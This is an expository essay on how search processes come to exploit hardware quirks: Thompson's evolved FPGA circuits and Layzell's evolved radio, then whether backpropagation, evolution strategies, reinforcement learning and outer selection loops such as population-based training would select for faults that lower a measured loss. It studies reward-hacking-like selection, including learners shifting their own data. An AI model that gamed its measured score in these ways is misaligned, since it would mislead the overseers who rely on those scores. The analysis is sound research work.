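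Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. These changes moved the boundary between high and low output. At 43 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. This did not surprise Thompson, because the circuit could measure time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

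To test how much the design depended on the part of the chip where it evolved, Thompson loaded the whole final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also did worse, but a different one performed perfectly.

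This is very nearly the test for a selected effect. The same bit strings were scored with the same formula in both regions, but the winner was different, so physical differences between the regions affected which candidate the search would keep. But the population had become genetically similar long before, so the test compared close relatives. It provides little evidence about whether a run started on other silicon would have ended with a very different design.

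### What Thompson and Layzell found inside

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a detailed investigation of how the circuit worked. The investigation took them months, according to Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*.

The circuit's output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low. The circuit was responding to the length of the high pulse that had just ended, which was 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. It took about 200 nanoseconds to settle on the right output. It could classify a single pulse correctly, although the evolutionary run had not required this.

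Thompson and Layzell divided the circuit into three parts. When the input went high at the start of a pulse, the logic of the first two parts forced all their feedback loops into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which held the output, was also static. No cell seemed to be doing anything for the rest of the pulse, but something must have kept changing, because long and short pulses produced different results.

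To check this, they measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed a signal from each loop to an outside pin and saw no activity. Very short pulses could still have gone unseen, so they built a detector from two of the chip's cells, and it found none. They then tried to reproduce the circuit, first in a digital simulation with many different delays and stray capacitances and then with separate chips, but neither version worked.

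From this evidence they ruled out most of the obvious explanations. The loops were not active undetected, and the circuit was not using metastability, in which a gate hovers for a while between 0 and 1, or timing the pulse by the gradual warming of the chip. They also ruled out beat frequencies, the slow rhythms that arise when two fast oscillations drift in and out of step. These had been a serious possibility because an earlier circuit that Thompson evolved in simulation had used a beat to produce a 4 kHz signal from gates with delays of about a nanosecond (Layzell 1998, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*).

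The circuit's behavior after the pulse was easier to explain. The first part began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depended on the pulse's length. The other two parts converted this difference into a steady high or low output, a step Thompson and Layzell could reproduce in simulation. The conversion required precise delays between the parts. All the unconnected cells lay beside or on the paths of the relevant signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells. The unconnected cells therefore fine-tuned the delays.

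Thompson and Layzell never identified the physical process that recorded the length of the pulse. They guessed that a small charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip during the pulse because of parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. Bird and Layzell still described this as only a possibility in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Thompson and Layzell did find that every high pulse reset the loops, so the circuit was very unlikely to develop a fault only after long use.

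### How the story has grown

Later accounts often make the circuit sound more fragile or mysterious than it was. It worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees and fairly well beyond it, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes it as working only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. The paper also attributes the influence of the unconnected cells to electromagnetic coupling, which was only one of the two explanations Thompson suggested. The cells only adjusted delays in a mechanism whose core was elsewhere, though readers can easily get the impression that the coupling explains how the whole circuit worked.

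The New Scientist article *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes the task as one that "appeared impossible for a human designer". Thompson, more cautiously, thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

The circuit lost 7 percent of its fitness when it was moved to another area of the same chip. Thompson and Layzell reported in 1999 only that it performed worse on a different chip of the same type. Even Layzell had overstated the point in 1998, when he wrote that the circuit failed to work in either case. Freethought Blogs' *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007) is closer to the evidence in saying that it did not work reliably on other chips.

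### The evolved radio

FPGAs are hard to study because an engineer cannot attach a probe to the individual cells. Layzell therefore built an "evolvable motherboard", with about 1,500 electronic switches that could join plug-in components in any combination. In one series of experiments, he used ten transistors as the components and aimed for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave without any input. Like Thompson, Layzell left out the capacitors that would normally set the timing.

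Transistors almost never oscillate if their connections are random. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation, the search had nothing to build on, so he decided to reward amplitude even if the signal was just noise. For a signal of amplitude a and frequency f, the fitness was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|),

where k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 samples taken over two milliseconds. A steady 25 kHz wave earns the maximum from the second term. A 20 kHz wave whose lowest frequency is 90 percent of its highest earns 0.9 × 20/25, or 72 percent of that maximum. If the frequency was 60 Hz or less, the circuit received only a. Layzell set this limit so that no circuit would get credit for picking up the hum of the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz. He had therefore already thought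 of one signal that might leak in from outside.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. These waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score, but not over longer periods.

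A circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current to pick up radio waves. The motherboard's copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance by observing that the output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone's hand came near and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person touched an earthed object.

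Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the circuit "cheated" by passing the hum of a nearby computer straight through to the oscilloscope. But the score came from a separate device that converted frequency into voltage, and the oscilloscope was where the problem showed up. "Cheated" is also a little unfair. The radio waves really did have the frequencies that the device measured, and the fault lay in Layzell's decision to reward amplified noise.

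### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Layzell's earlier work produced a circuit with a dependence perhaps stranger than the radio's. He tried to evolve a NOT gate, which gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low one, from two transistors. A computer measured the output voltages through its own converter card, and the score was the difference between the outputs for 50 low inputs and those for 50 high inputs. After about 2,000 generations with hardly any progress, a near-perfect gate appeared within another 50 generations.

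Judging by its circuit diagram, this gate should not have worked, because it had no connection to 0 volts and the current had nowhere to go. Layzell found that the current was leaving through the oscilloscope he had attached to watch the output. When he unplugged it, the gate stopped working. The circuit worked again in a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, which confirmed the explanation. The oscilloscope had no role in the scoring, but it had become part of the circuit because it was connected throughout the run.

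The gate scored almost the same when Layzell plugged in other transistors, so it did not depend on particular ones. The oscillators were more sensitive, and replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent.

Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. After Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off. Bird and Layzell concluded that a tiny disturbance in the power supply had passed through extensive filtering and stopped the oscillation. To start oscillating, the circuit needed the motherboard's switches to be set in the same order as before, probably because that order left a particular charge behind.

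Some uses of the hardware were less delicate. In another experiment, Layzell had the search improve a poor NOT gate he had designed. The gate's fitness tripled over 470 generations, mainly because the search added parallel paths to 0 volts. Each switch has a resistance of about 50 ohms, and several in parallel have a lower combined resistance. An engineer could have predicted this from Ohm's law, but might well have thought of the switches only as connections and overlooked their resistance.

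### Dependence on the surroundings and effects on them

The search kept circuits because of physical effects inside the chip or on the board. In Thompson's discriminator, activity in an unconnected cell altered its neighbours through a route that circuit diagrams don't show, and the score fell when he suppressed that activity. The search selected for this effect even though the design was a string of 1,800 bits that contained no plan or other representation.

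Selection would favor a circuit's effect on something outside itself only if the circuit scored better because of that effect. Neither Thompson nor Bird and Layzell reported such a case. The radios received waves that the computers were emitting anyway, and the discriminator depended on the temperature around it but did not gain its score by heating anything. A circuit might have gained by disturbing the integrator so that it gave a false reading, or by leaving a charge on the chip that spoiled the next candidate's test and so improved the first circuit's rank. Thompson reset the chip before each test to remove anything left over from the previous one.

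The NOT gate comes closest to a case of the search affecting the outside world. Its current flowed out through the oscilloscope, and it would have scored badly without that current, so strictly speaking the search retained an effect on an object outside the board. But the current was well under a millionth of an ampere, and the oscilloscope served only as a resistor and didn't have to change for the circuit to succeed.

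Bird and Layzell thought the radio was important for a different reason. They argued that a search can produce a new kind of sensor only if the device is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of influence. In their view, a simulation cannot do this because the programmer has to specify in advance everything the simulated circuit could respond to.

Their only earlier example was a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. Whenever the device did what he wanted, he increased the current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although nobody had given it any part for detecting sound. More recently, *Evolution in Materio*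 reported a tone discriminator, loosely based on Thompson's, that used a material other than a programmable chip. It separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz, though not every attempt succeeded.

An ordinary computer chip is also in the physical world, but its designers work hard to prevent the other two conditions. Gordon and Bentley explain that manufacturers specify ranges of temperature, voltage and timing within which every gate has time to settle at 0 or 1 before the next step uses its output. Within those ranges, small physical differences between chips don't affect the result. Thompson deliberately left this protection out of his circuit.

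### A partial replication on modern chips

For many years, few people could repeat Thompson's experiment, because Xilinx discontinued the chip and manufacturers stopped publishing the format of the bits that configure their FPGAs. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* invited readers to try again with newer open-source tools. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) tried again on the Lattice iCE40, an inexpensive chip whose format other engineers had already worked out. They used 96 blocks of cells and, like Thompson, no clock.

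The same hand-made oscillator ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model. That 6 percent difference between supposedly identical chips leaves plenty for a search to exploit. A search then evolved an oscillator to match a chosen frequency, scoring each circuit by how many times per second its output rose past 2 volts. A circuit reached the maximum score in about 75 generations. Its output was a high voltage with irregular dips, and its frequency strayed by up to 100 Hz across repeated measurements. A count over one second could not distinguish this from a regular wave.

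On two of three other chips, this circuit produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output disappeared, but normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. These results are better evidence that a circuit can depend on a single chip than Thompson's move to another region. But this circuit was an oscillator, and in 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working on the tone discriminator.

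### Scoring on several chips at once

Thompson had already proposed a remedy in his original paper. The discriminator worked throughout the range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and its descendants adapted quickly to new chips. He therefore planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that exploited a quirk of one chip would do badly on the others, so the quirk would no longer give it an advantage.

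Layzell agreed that scoring circuits on several chips was the only practical way to evolve ones that work across a wide range of temperatures without restricting their design in advance. A single chip could not change temperature quickly enough during a test, and trying might damage its packaging. But he worried that using several chips prevents the search from exploiting any property that varies between them, because he suspected that many useful properties remained to be discovered.

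Gordon and Bentley report that Thompson carried out the plan by further evolving the final population from the original experiment on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. These conditions covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the position on the chip. They report that some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

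Varied tests do not always produce a general solution, though. The same review describes attempts by Miller and Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. The search used a new random selection of the possible inputs in every generation, but it still failed to find a circuit that worked for all of them.

Simulation doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a search can exploit errors in the simulator. John Koza and colleagues used a standard simulator and evolved many circuits that they could not build, because the simulator allowed, for example, impossibly large currents. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had circuits that worked only on the hardware, so they began testing some candidates in each generation in simulation and others on a real chip. This made designs that relied on the peculiarities of either less likely to survive.

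In a later experiment, Thompson and Layzell again scored circuits under varied conditions, so exploiting the quirks of any one chip gave no advantage. They also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip, which the original discriminator had never done. Its behaviour could therefore be predicted from its logic alone, although Gordon and Bentley note that nothing in the set-up required a digital design.

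## Does the search method decide whether hardware quirks are exploited?

Thompson's circuits came to depend on their chip because the search compared measured voltages. Engineers instead train almost all large neural networks by backpropagation, which applies calculus to the program as written to work out how the loss depends on each weight. Byrnes argues that this gives some protection against hardware faults. If a set of weights happened to improve its own score by corrupting it, trial and error would keep those weights, but backpropagation would be about as likely to drop them as to keep them.

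The argument holds for a fault that changes only the recorded loss. It is weaker for faults that change the numbers used to compute the gradient, and it does not apply when engineers choose between whole training runs by their measured results.

### What the gradient leaves out

During training, the software first runs the model forwards, from the input to the loss, and keeps the intermediate values. Backpropagation then works backwards through the same operations, with a fixed rule for each. For the multiplication c = ab, a small change in a changes c by b times as much, so the factor is b. Multiplying the factors along the path from a weight to the loss gives the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Programmers have supplied a rule for every operation in the program, but none for a memory row that disturbs its neighbours, because the program contains no such operation. Backpropagation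 therefore calculates ∇f, the slope of the nominal loss f, even on a machine where the computed loss F is different.

The gradient calculation does not use the recorded loss. If the nominal loss is (x − 3)² + 1, its slope is 2(x − 3), which depends on x but not on the loss value stored in memory. One reader of Byrnes's post had assumed that the gradient would push the weights toward corrupting the memory if that lowered the loss. But the corruption lowers only the recorded loss, F, while the gradient is computed from the nominal loss, f.

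Numerical differentiation estimates a slope by running the program, changing one weight by a tiny amount, running it again and comparing the two losses. Both losses come from the physical machine, so the result is an estimate of the slope of F. The method is also much slower than backpropagation. For a network with a million weights, it needs 1,000,001 runs to compute a single gradient, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass. Developers therefore had a strong reason to use backpropagation whether or not it was safer.

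### A toy case

Suppose a model has a single weight x and the nominal loss f(x) = (x − 3)² + 1, which is lowest at x = 3, where it equals 1. A fault makes the machine return a loss of 0 whenever x is between 7.0 and 7.1, although the nominal loss there is at least 17.

Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size from x. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 8, it goes as follows.

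| Step | x | Nominal loss f | Recorded loss F | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 26.00 | 26.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 17.00 | 0.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 6.20 | 11.24 | 11.24 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 7.55 | 7.55 | 5.12 |
| 20 | 3.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first step lands in the faulty range, and the recorded loss drops to 0. But the slope of f is still 8, so the next step moves x to 6.2, and the search approaches 3 as it would without the fault.

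A hill climber, the simplest kind of trial-and-error search, tries a change and keeps it if the recorded loss falls. Starting from 8 with steps of 0.5, it moves to 7.5 and then to 7.0, where the recorded loss is 0. The search stays there because every point outside the faulty range has a recorded loss of at least 1, so no later trial can lower it. This is a selected effect, because on a repaired machine the search would have continued to 3. But the search had to land in the faulty range first, and steps of 0.4 would have skipped it by going from 7.2 to 6.8.

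Numerical differentiation behaves more erratically. If both readings fall inside the faulty range, the estimated slope is 0 and x stops moving. If only one does, the estimate is far off. At x = 7.0, for example, readings at 6.99 and 7.01 give a slope of about −846 instead of 8, and the next step moves x to about 92. Byrnes expects numerical differentiation to keep a helpful fault and improve on it, but that claim seems too strong for a fault with edges this sharp.

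Evolution strategies avoid some of this trouble by averaging. They create many random variations of the current weights, measure the score of each, and shift the weights towards the variations that did well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the estimated gradient as

(1/σ) × the average of v · F(μ + σv),

where μ is the current set of weights, v is random noise and σ is the spread of the variations. (They write f for the score, but it is the measured score, which is F in Byrnes's notation.) When the score is a loss, the search moves in the opposite direction. The formula contains no derivative of the program, so everything the search learns about a candidate comes from its measured score.

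In the toy case, the outcome depends on σ, the spread of the variations. With σ = 0.1, many variations around x = 7 land in the faulty range. Their false zeros pull the search towards the range with a strength of up to about 39, while f pulls the other way with a strength of 8, so a search that takes small steps gets stuck there. With σ = 0.5, few variations land in the range, the pull towards it never exceeds about 1.7, and the search continues to x = 3. A method that responds to F can therefore still miss a fault that is narrow compared with the spread of its variations.

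### Computing with underflow

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an experiment that comes close to testing the argument. A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. It then usually applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative numbers with 0. Without activation functions, extra layers are useless in theory. For example, if one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, a single layer that multiplies by six gives the same result.

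Real computers do not follow these rules exactly. In the common 32-bit format float32, the smallest positive number that can be stored at full precision is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The gap between 0 and m is millions of times as wide as the gap between m and the next number up. Some systems fill the gap below m with less precise numbers. TensorFlow, the software OpenAI used, did so only for matrix multiplications and otherwise replaced any result in that gap with 0, which is called underflow.

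For example, let a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m. In exact arithmetic, (a + b) × c is 0.9. In the machine, a + b is 0.9m, which underflows to 0, and multiplying by c leaves 0. But a × c + b × c gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The order of addition can also matter. The sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m should be 1.9m, but the machine gets m if it adds the first two numbers first and 2.5m if it adds the last two first, because each of those partial sums underflows to 0.

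The values inside a network are normally far larger in magnitude than 10⁻³⁸, so OpenAI's program scaled them down by dividing the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵, then multiplied the final result by the same number. This division turns 0.5 into exactly m. In each layer, anything between −0.5 and 0.5 on the original scale therefore became 0, while values outside that range passed through, which gave the network a kind of activation function.

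The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. With backpropagation, the three-layer network classified 94 percent of the training images and 92 percent of the test images correctly. With evolution strategies and the scaled values, it classified over 99 percent of the training images and 96.7 percent of the test images correctly. The training result is the clearer sign that the search used underflow, because a truly linear network could not fit the training images so closely.

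OpenAI gives the same explanation as Byrnes. Differentiation software has no rule for underflow and treats each layer as exactly linear, whereas evolution strategies need only the measured score. However, the write-up does not make clear whether the backpropagation run also used the scaled values. If it did not, the runs differed in scaling as well as search method, which makes the comparison less conclusive.

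### Number formats and stray physics

Underflow is a documented property of the machine. An engineering standard defines the float32 format, and a software setting controls whether tiny results become 0. Two healthy chips with the same settings give the same answer at any normal temperature. But Thompson's tone discriminator relied on undocumented properties that varied from one part of the chip to another.

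In Byrnes's bunker test, a program that reproduced the float32 rules under encryption at the bottom of the ocean would underflow at the same values, so the network would still recognise digits. If we count only the formula on paper as the algorithm as written, f and F differ in this experiment wherever underflow occurs. If we also count the float32 rules, f = F everywhere, and backpropagation gets the slope of f wrong.

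The experiment therefore supports one part of Byrnes's argument, that trial and error can use properties of the machine that backpropagation has no rule for. It is much weaker evidence that a search would find and use a physical fault, because OpenAI set up the network so that the quirk would matter, and the quirk was the same in every candidate and at every step.

### A language model without activation functions

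The network in the 2017 experiment had only about 670,000 weights. Jakob Foerster, who wrote up the experiment for OpenAI, also co-wrote *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al.), which applies the idea to a language model. The model stores its weights and intermediate values as int8 numbers, which are whole numbers from −127 to 127. Anything outside this range is clipped to the nearest number inside it, so 100 + 100 gives 127. The model has no activation functions and relies on this clipping instead.

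The EGGROLL training method makes it practical to test a very large number of variations. For each variation, ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every weight, which is 65,536 numbers for a 256 by 256 grid. EGGROLL fills the same grid by multiplying a column of 256 random numbers by a row of 256, so it needs only 512. For models with billions of weights, this makes training about a hundred times faster.

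In the int8 experiment, the search tested variations in opposite pairs, one with a random change added and one with it subtracted, and recorded only which did better. It combined these results and moved a weight up or down by one unit if the evidence for the move passed a threshold. The model had six layers and about 4.9 million weights, and it predicted the next character of a text. With 1,048,576 variations per step, its best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte. A conventional model of the same depth and width, trained with backpropagation on batches of the same size, reached 3.58. Both results are very weak by current standards, as the int8 model gave the correct next byte a typical probability of about 9.5 percent and the conventional model about 8.4 percent.

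The largest population needed around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the backpropagation run. The two models also had different designs. One was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time, and the other was a transformer, the usual design for language models. The small difference in loss therefore doesn't show that evolution strategies are the better method, or how much the clipping contributed. The experiment does show that a language model can learn with no nonlinearity except a number format's limits. Like underflow, those limits are documented and identical on every working chip.

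EGGROLL's speed may matter more for Byrnes's argument than the int8 model does. Backpropagation is an easy precaution as long as developers would use it anyway. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to fine-tune existing models. One with 14 billion weights improved from 13 to 30 percent accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a simpler arithmetic task, a smaller model reached 35 percent with EGGROLL and 23 percent with a common reinforcement learning method, given the same hardware and time. If trial and error becomes competitive for more kinds of training, developers may switch to it without noticing that they have lost the protection backpropagation gave them.

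However, evolution strategies may be less sensitive to faults in very large models. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if the spread of the variations shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows, the update approaches the ordinary gradient of the measured score at the current weights. The proof still holds if the score jumps suddenly elsewhere, as long as the variations almost never reach those jumps. A fault that appears only at distant settings of the weights would then not affect the search.

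### When measurements enter the gradient

Backpropagation can adapt to real physics if it works with measured values. The clearest examples are physical neural networks, in which light, sound or an analogue circuit does part of the computation. *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), explains that engineers can train a digital simulation of such a device and then copy the settings to the hardware. But the simulation may leave out noise, misalignment and flaws in the material.

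In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) ran the forward pass on the real device and used a digital model only for the backward pass. Suppose a device should output y = 2x, but a flaw makes it output 2x + 0.5, and the target is 4. Training in simulation gives x = 2, for which the real device outputs 4.5. With their method, the software measures that 4.5 and multiplies the error of 0.5 by the digital model's slope of 2. The flaw doesn't change the slope, so training lowers x until the measured output is 4, at x = 1.75, which is correct only for a device with that flaw.

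One of their devices sent laser pulses through a crystal five times to recognise spoken vowels. It classified 93 percent of them correctly after training with the combined method, but at most about 40 percent after training in simulation, even though the simulation was very accurate. Another device used the vibrations of a metal plate to recognise handwritten digits and reached 87 percent. When Wright and colleagues removed the plate from the computation and trained the rest alone, accuracy was close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, so the network was relying on the plate.

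The same thing could happen on a digital chip, because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the physical forward pass. If a chip always added 0.5 to one of those values, backpropagation would tend to find weights that compensated. Backpropagation might even have made some use of underflow in OpenAI's network, because the forward values would have included the zeros produced by underflow, and the gradient rule for a linear layer might have been close enough to the true slope to help.

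Backpropagation can therefore adapt to a quirk only if the quirk changes values that the gradient calculation uses and the written rules give roughly the right direction for improvement. Momeni and colleagues state the second condition for physical networks, where the digital model's gradient has to align only approximately with the true one. A memory fault that changes only the recorded loss meets neither condition.

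Physical networks may eventually stop using backpropagation altogether. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that most still need a digital computer for training because backpropagation is hard to carry out in a physical system. The paper's alternative uses only forward passes and was tested on a simulated optical network. On a real device, such a method would respond to the device's actual behavior, including its faults.

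### Faults in the backward pass

A fault can also corrupt the gradient. Suppose that, in the toy case, the machine also reads the slope as 0 between 7.0 and 7.1. Gradient descent from 8 still lands on 7.0, but now it stays there, because a slope of 0 leaves the weight unchanged at each later step. Neither the gradient nor the low recorded loss led the search to this point.

Something similar can happen in real training software. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models. Most training programs clip the gradient, which means that if its overall length G exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies it by τ/G. When a flipped bit made G infinite, this factor became 0 and the program ignored the whole batch. The weights then changed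 only through momentum, a running average of earlier gradients.

Without clipping, a single corrupted gradient could stop the training. The program divided each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so once that average became infinite, every later update to the affected weights was 0.

In these experiments, though, the researchers, not the frozen weights, caused the faults. For the effect to be selected, particular weights would have to trigger the fault reliably, and even then the fault would only preserve those weights. Byrnes accepts that a memory fault could disrupt the gradient calculation, but doubts that it would usually perpetuate itself and then lead the search to better versions of the same fault. The frozen runs fit this view, since the search cannot refine a fault once the weights stop changing.

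Faults in the backward pass affected learning much more than faults in the forward pass, and neither kind helped. The smallest model reached an evaluation loss of 4.30 after 1,000 fault-free steps. With faults in one part of the backward pass, the loss was 7.38 when they occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, the damage was too small to measure. Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector that repeats a step if the update looks abnormal. In longer runs with occasional faults, the detector lowered the loss from 3.61 to the fault-free value of 3.50 and added about 1 percent to the running time.

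Real faults are less regular than injected ones. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's checks because they sometimes produced wrong results without warning. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that made every calculation repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The error in the gradient at a single step never exceeded 5.1 percent of the gradient's length.

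Over many training steps, the weights on the faulty servers moved steadily away from those on the healthy one, while the training loss stayed nearly identical. The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the servers, although some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss function then makes the paths diverge. In fine-tuning, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. The exception was a run whose loss jumped near the end, producing a model that answered every question wrong on one question-answering test.

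These results complicate the test for a selected effect, because the final weights would have been different on other hardware even though the errors gave them no visible advantage. To show that an effect was selected, an experimenter would also need to show that the winning weights score better with the fault than without it. The hill climber's choice of 7.0 passes this test, because it scores 0 on the faulty machine and 17 on a healthy one. The nearly identical losses that Ma and colleagues recorded suggest that their models would fail it.

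### Measured rewards

Backpropagation offers less protection in reinforcement learning, because a measured number then enters the update directly. In REINFORCE, one of the basic methods, the update to the weights is proportional to

R × ∇ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took and R is the reward it received. Backpropagation supplies the second factor, but the machine reads the first from whatever computes the reward. The formula closely resembles the one for evolution strategies, except that the random variation is in the actions instead of the weights.

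Suppose a model chooses between two answers with equal probability and both deserve a reward of 1. On average, the updates cancel out. If a fault makes the machine record 2 for the second answer, the updates no longer cancel, and the model gives that answer more and more often. A fault in a test program or a sensor could have the same effect.

A pure model-fitting search has no rewards, so this limit applies only to what developers do with the model afterwards. That often includes reinforcement learning, which is the usual way to make a language model better at reasoning after training it on text.

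### Selection around the training run

Even a pure model-fitting search usually has an outer loop, in which engineers or their software train several models and keep the one with the best measured result. They may compare different settings, designs or checkpoints. This comparison uses F and does not involve backpropagation.

In the toy case, a single run of gradient descent is enough to show the problem. The run moves past the fault at x = 7.0, but an outer loop that selects among its checkpoints can still return to it. An engineer who saved x after every step and kept the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss would choose 7.0, where the recorded loss is 0, over 3.06, where it is 1.00.

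However, most outer loops are fairly weak searches. An engineer who picks the best of 1,000 runs might well find a fault that helps one run in a few hundred, but would have almost no chance of finding one that requires dozens of weights to have exact values, because no run is likely to have them. An outer loop becomes more powerful if it selects repeatedly and each round builds on the last.

Population-based training trains a group of models side by side and stops at regular intervals to compare them. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of models from the best fifth, including their weights, and then makes random changes to settings such as the step size. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates whether this kind of outer loop changes what a learner does. In its experiments, which involve no hardware faults, the learner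 can improve its score by changing the data it will later receive, although the designer wants it to improve only by predicting well.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is based on the squared errors. If its guesses didn't affect the numbers, the best guess would be 0 for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing 0 for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the first, which lowers the total to about 1.25.

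Ordinary gradient descent keeps the second guess near 0, because the gradient reflects the added loss of 0.25 in the current round but not the lower loss in the next. With population-based training, learners often ended up guessing above 0.5, especially in large groups with short intervals between comparisons. This is probably because a few unusual data points sometimes push a learner's guess above 0.5. The learner's loss then falls, and the outer loop copies its weights to others. This can happen without any learner representing the connection between the guess and the later data.

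The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set up the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect. It did under plain REINFORCE, but it often cooperated under population-based training with a large population.

This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every round, so it could not have been rewarding long-term results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is now receiving the benefit. The outer loop would then copy it because cooperation goes together with high rewards. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, without an outer loop. In three of five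 runs, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. A supposedly short-sighted learner can therefore pick up such an effect without an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations change its readers' interests and affect which readers stay. Population-based training improved prediction accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. It caused more change even at the same accuracy, though only when accuracy was above 60 percent. They built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result concerns the effect of the outer loop and provides little evidence about real news readers.

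The same mechanism could work through hardware. An outer loop copies the weights with the best measured score, whether the score improved because of better predictions, easier data or a flipped bit. Postdictive training would remove the incentive in these experiments, but it would not correct a wrongly measured loss. The hardware case is still an inference, because Krueger and colleagues tested only effects that pass through the data.

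Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it changed. This reduced the behaviour in the first two tests almost to the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well in the news simulation. A similar precaution against hardware faults would be to score each candidate on a different machine from the one that trained it, much as Thompson scored circuits on several chips. In the toy case, a healthy second machine would give 17 at x = 7.0, and the outer loop would reject that checkpoint.

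A second machine would not help if the physical effect were part of what the engineers wanted to measure. Many outer loops compare models by speed or energy use as well as loss, and the intended score for speed or energy use is the reading from the physical machine.

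## What happens when running time or energy use is part of the score?

When engineers score candidates by running time or energy use, the search will favour some candidates for their physical effects, even on a faultless machine. Engineers may rank programs by measured speed or energy use, or discard any that take too long. They may also test several network designs on a phone and keep the most accurate one that runs within, say, 30 milliseconds.

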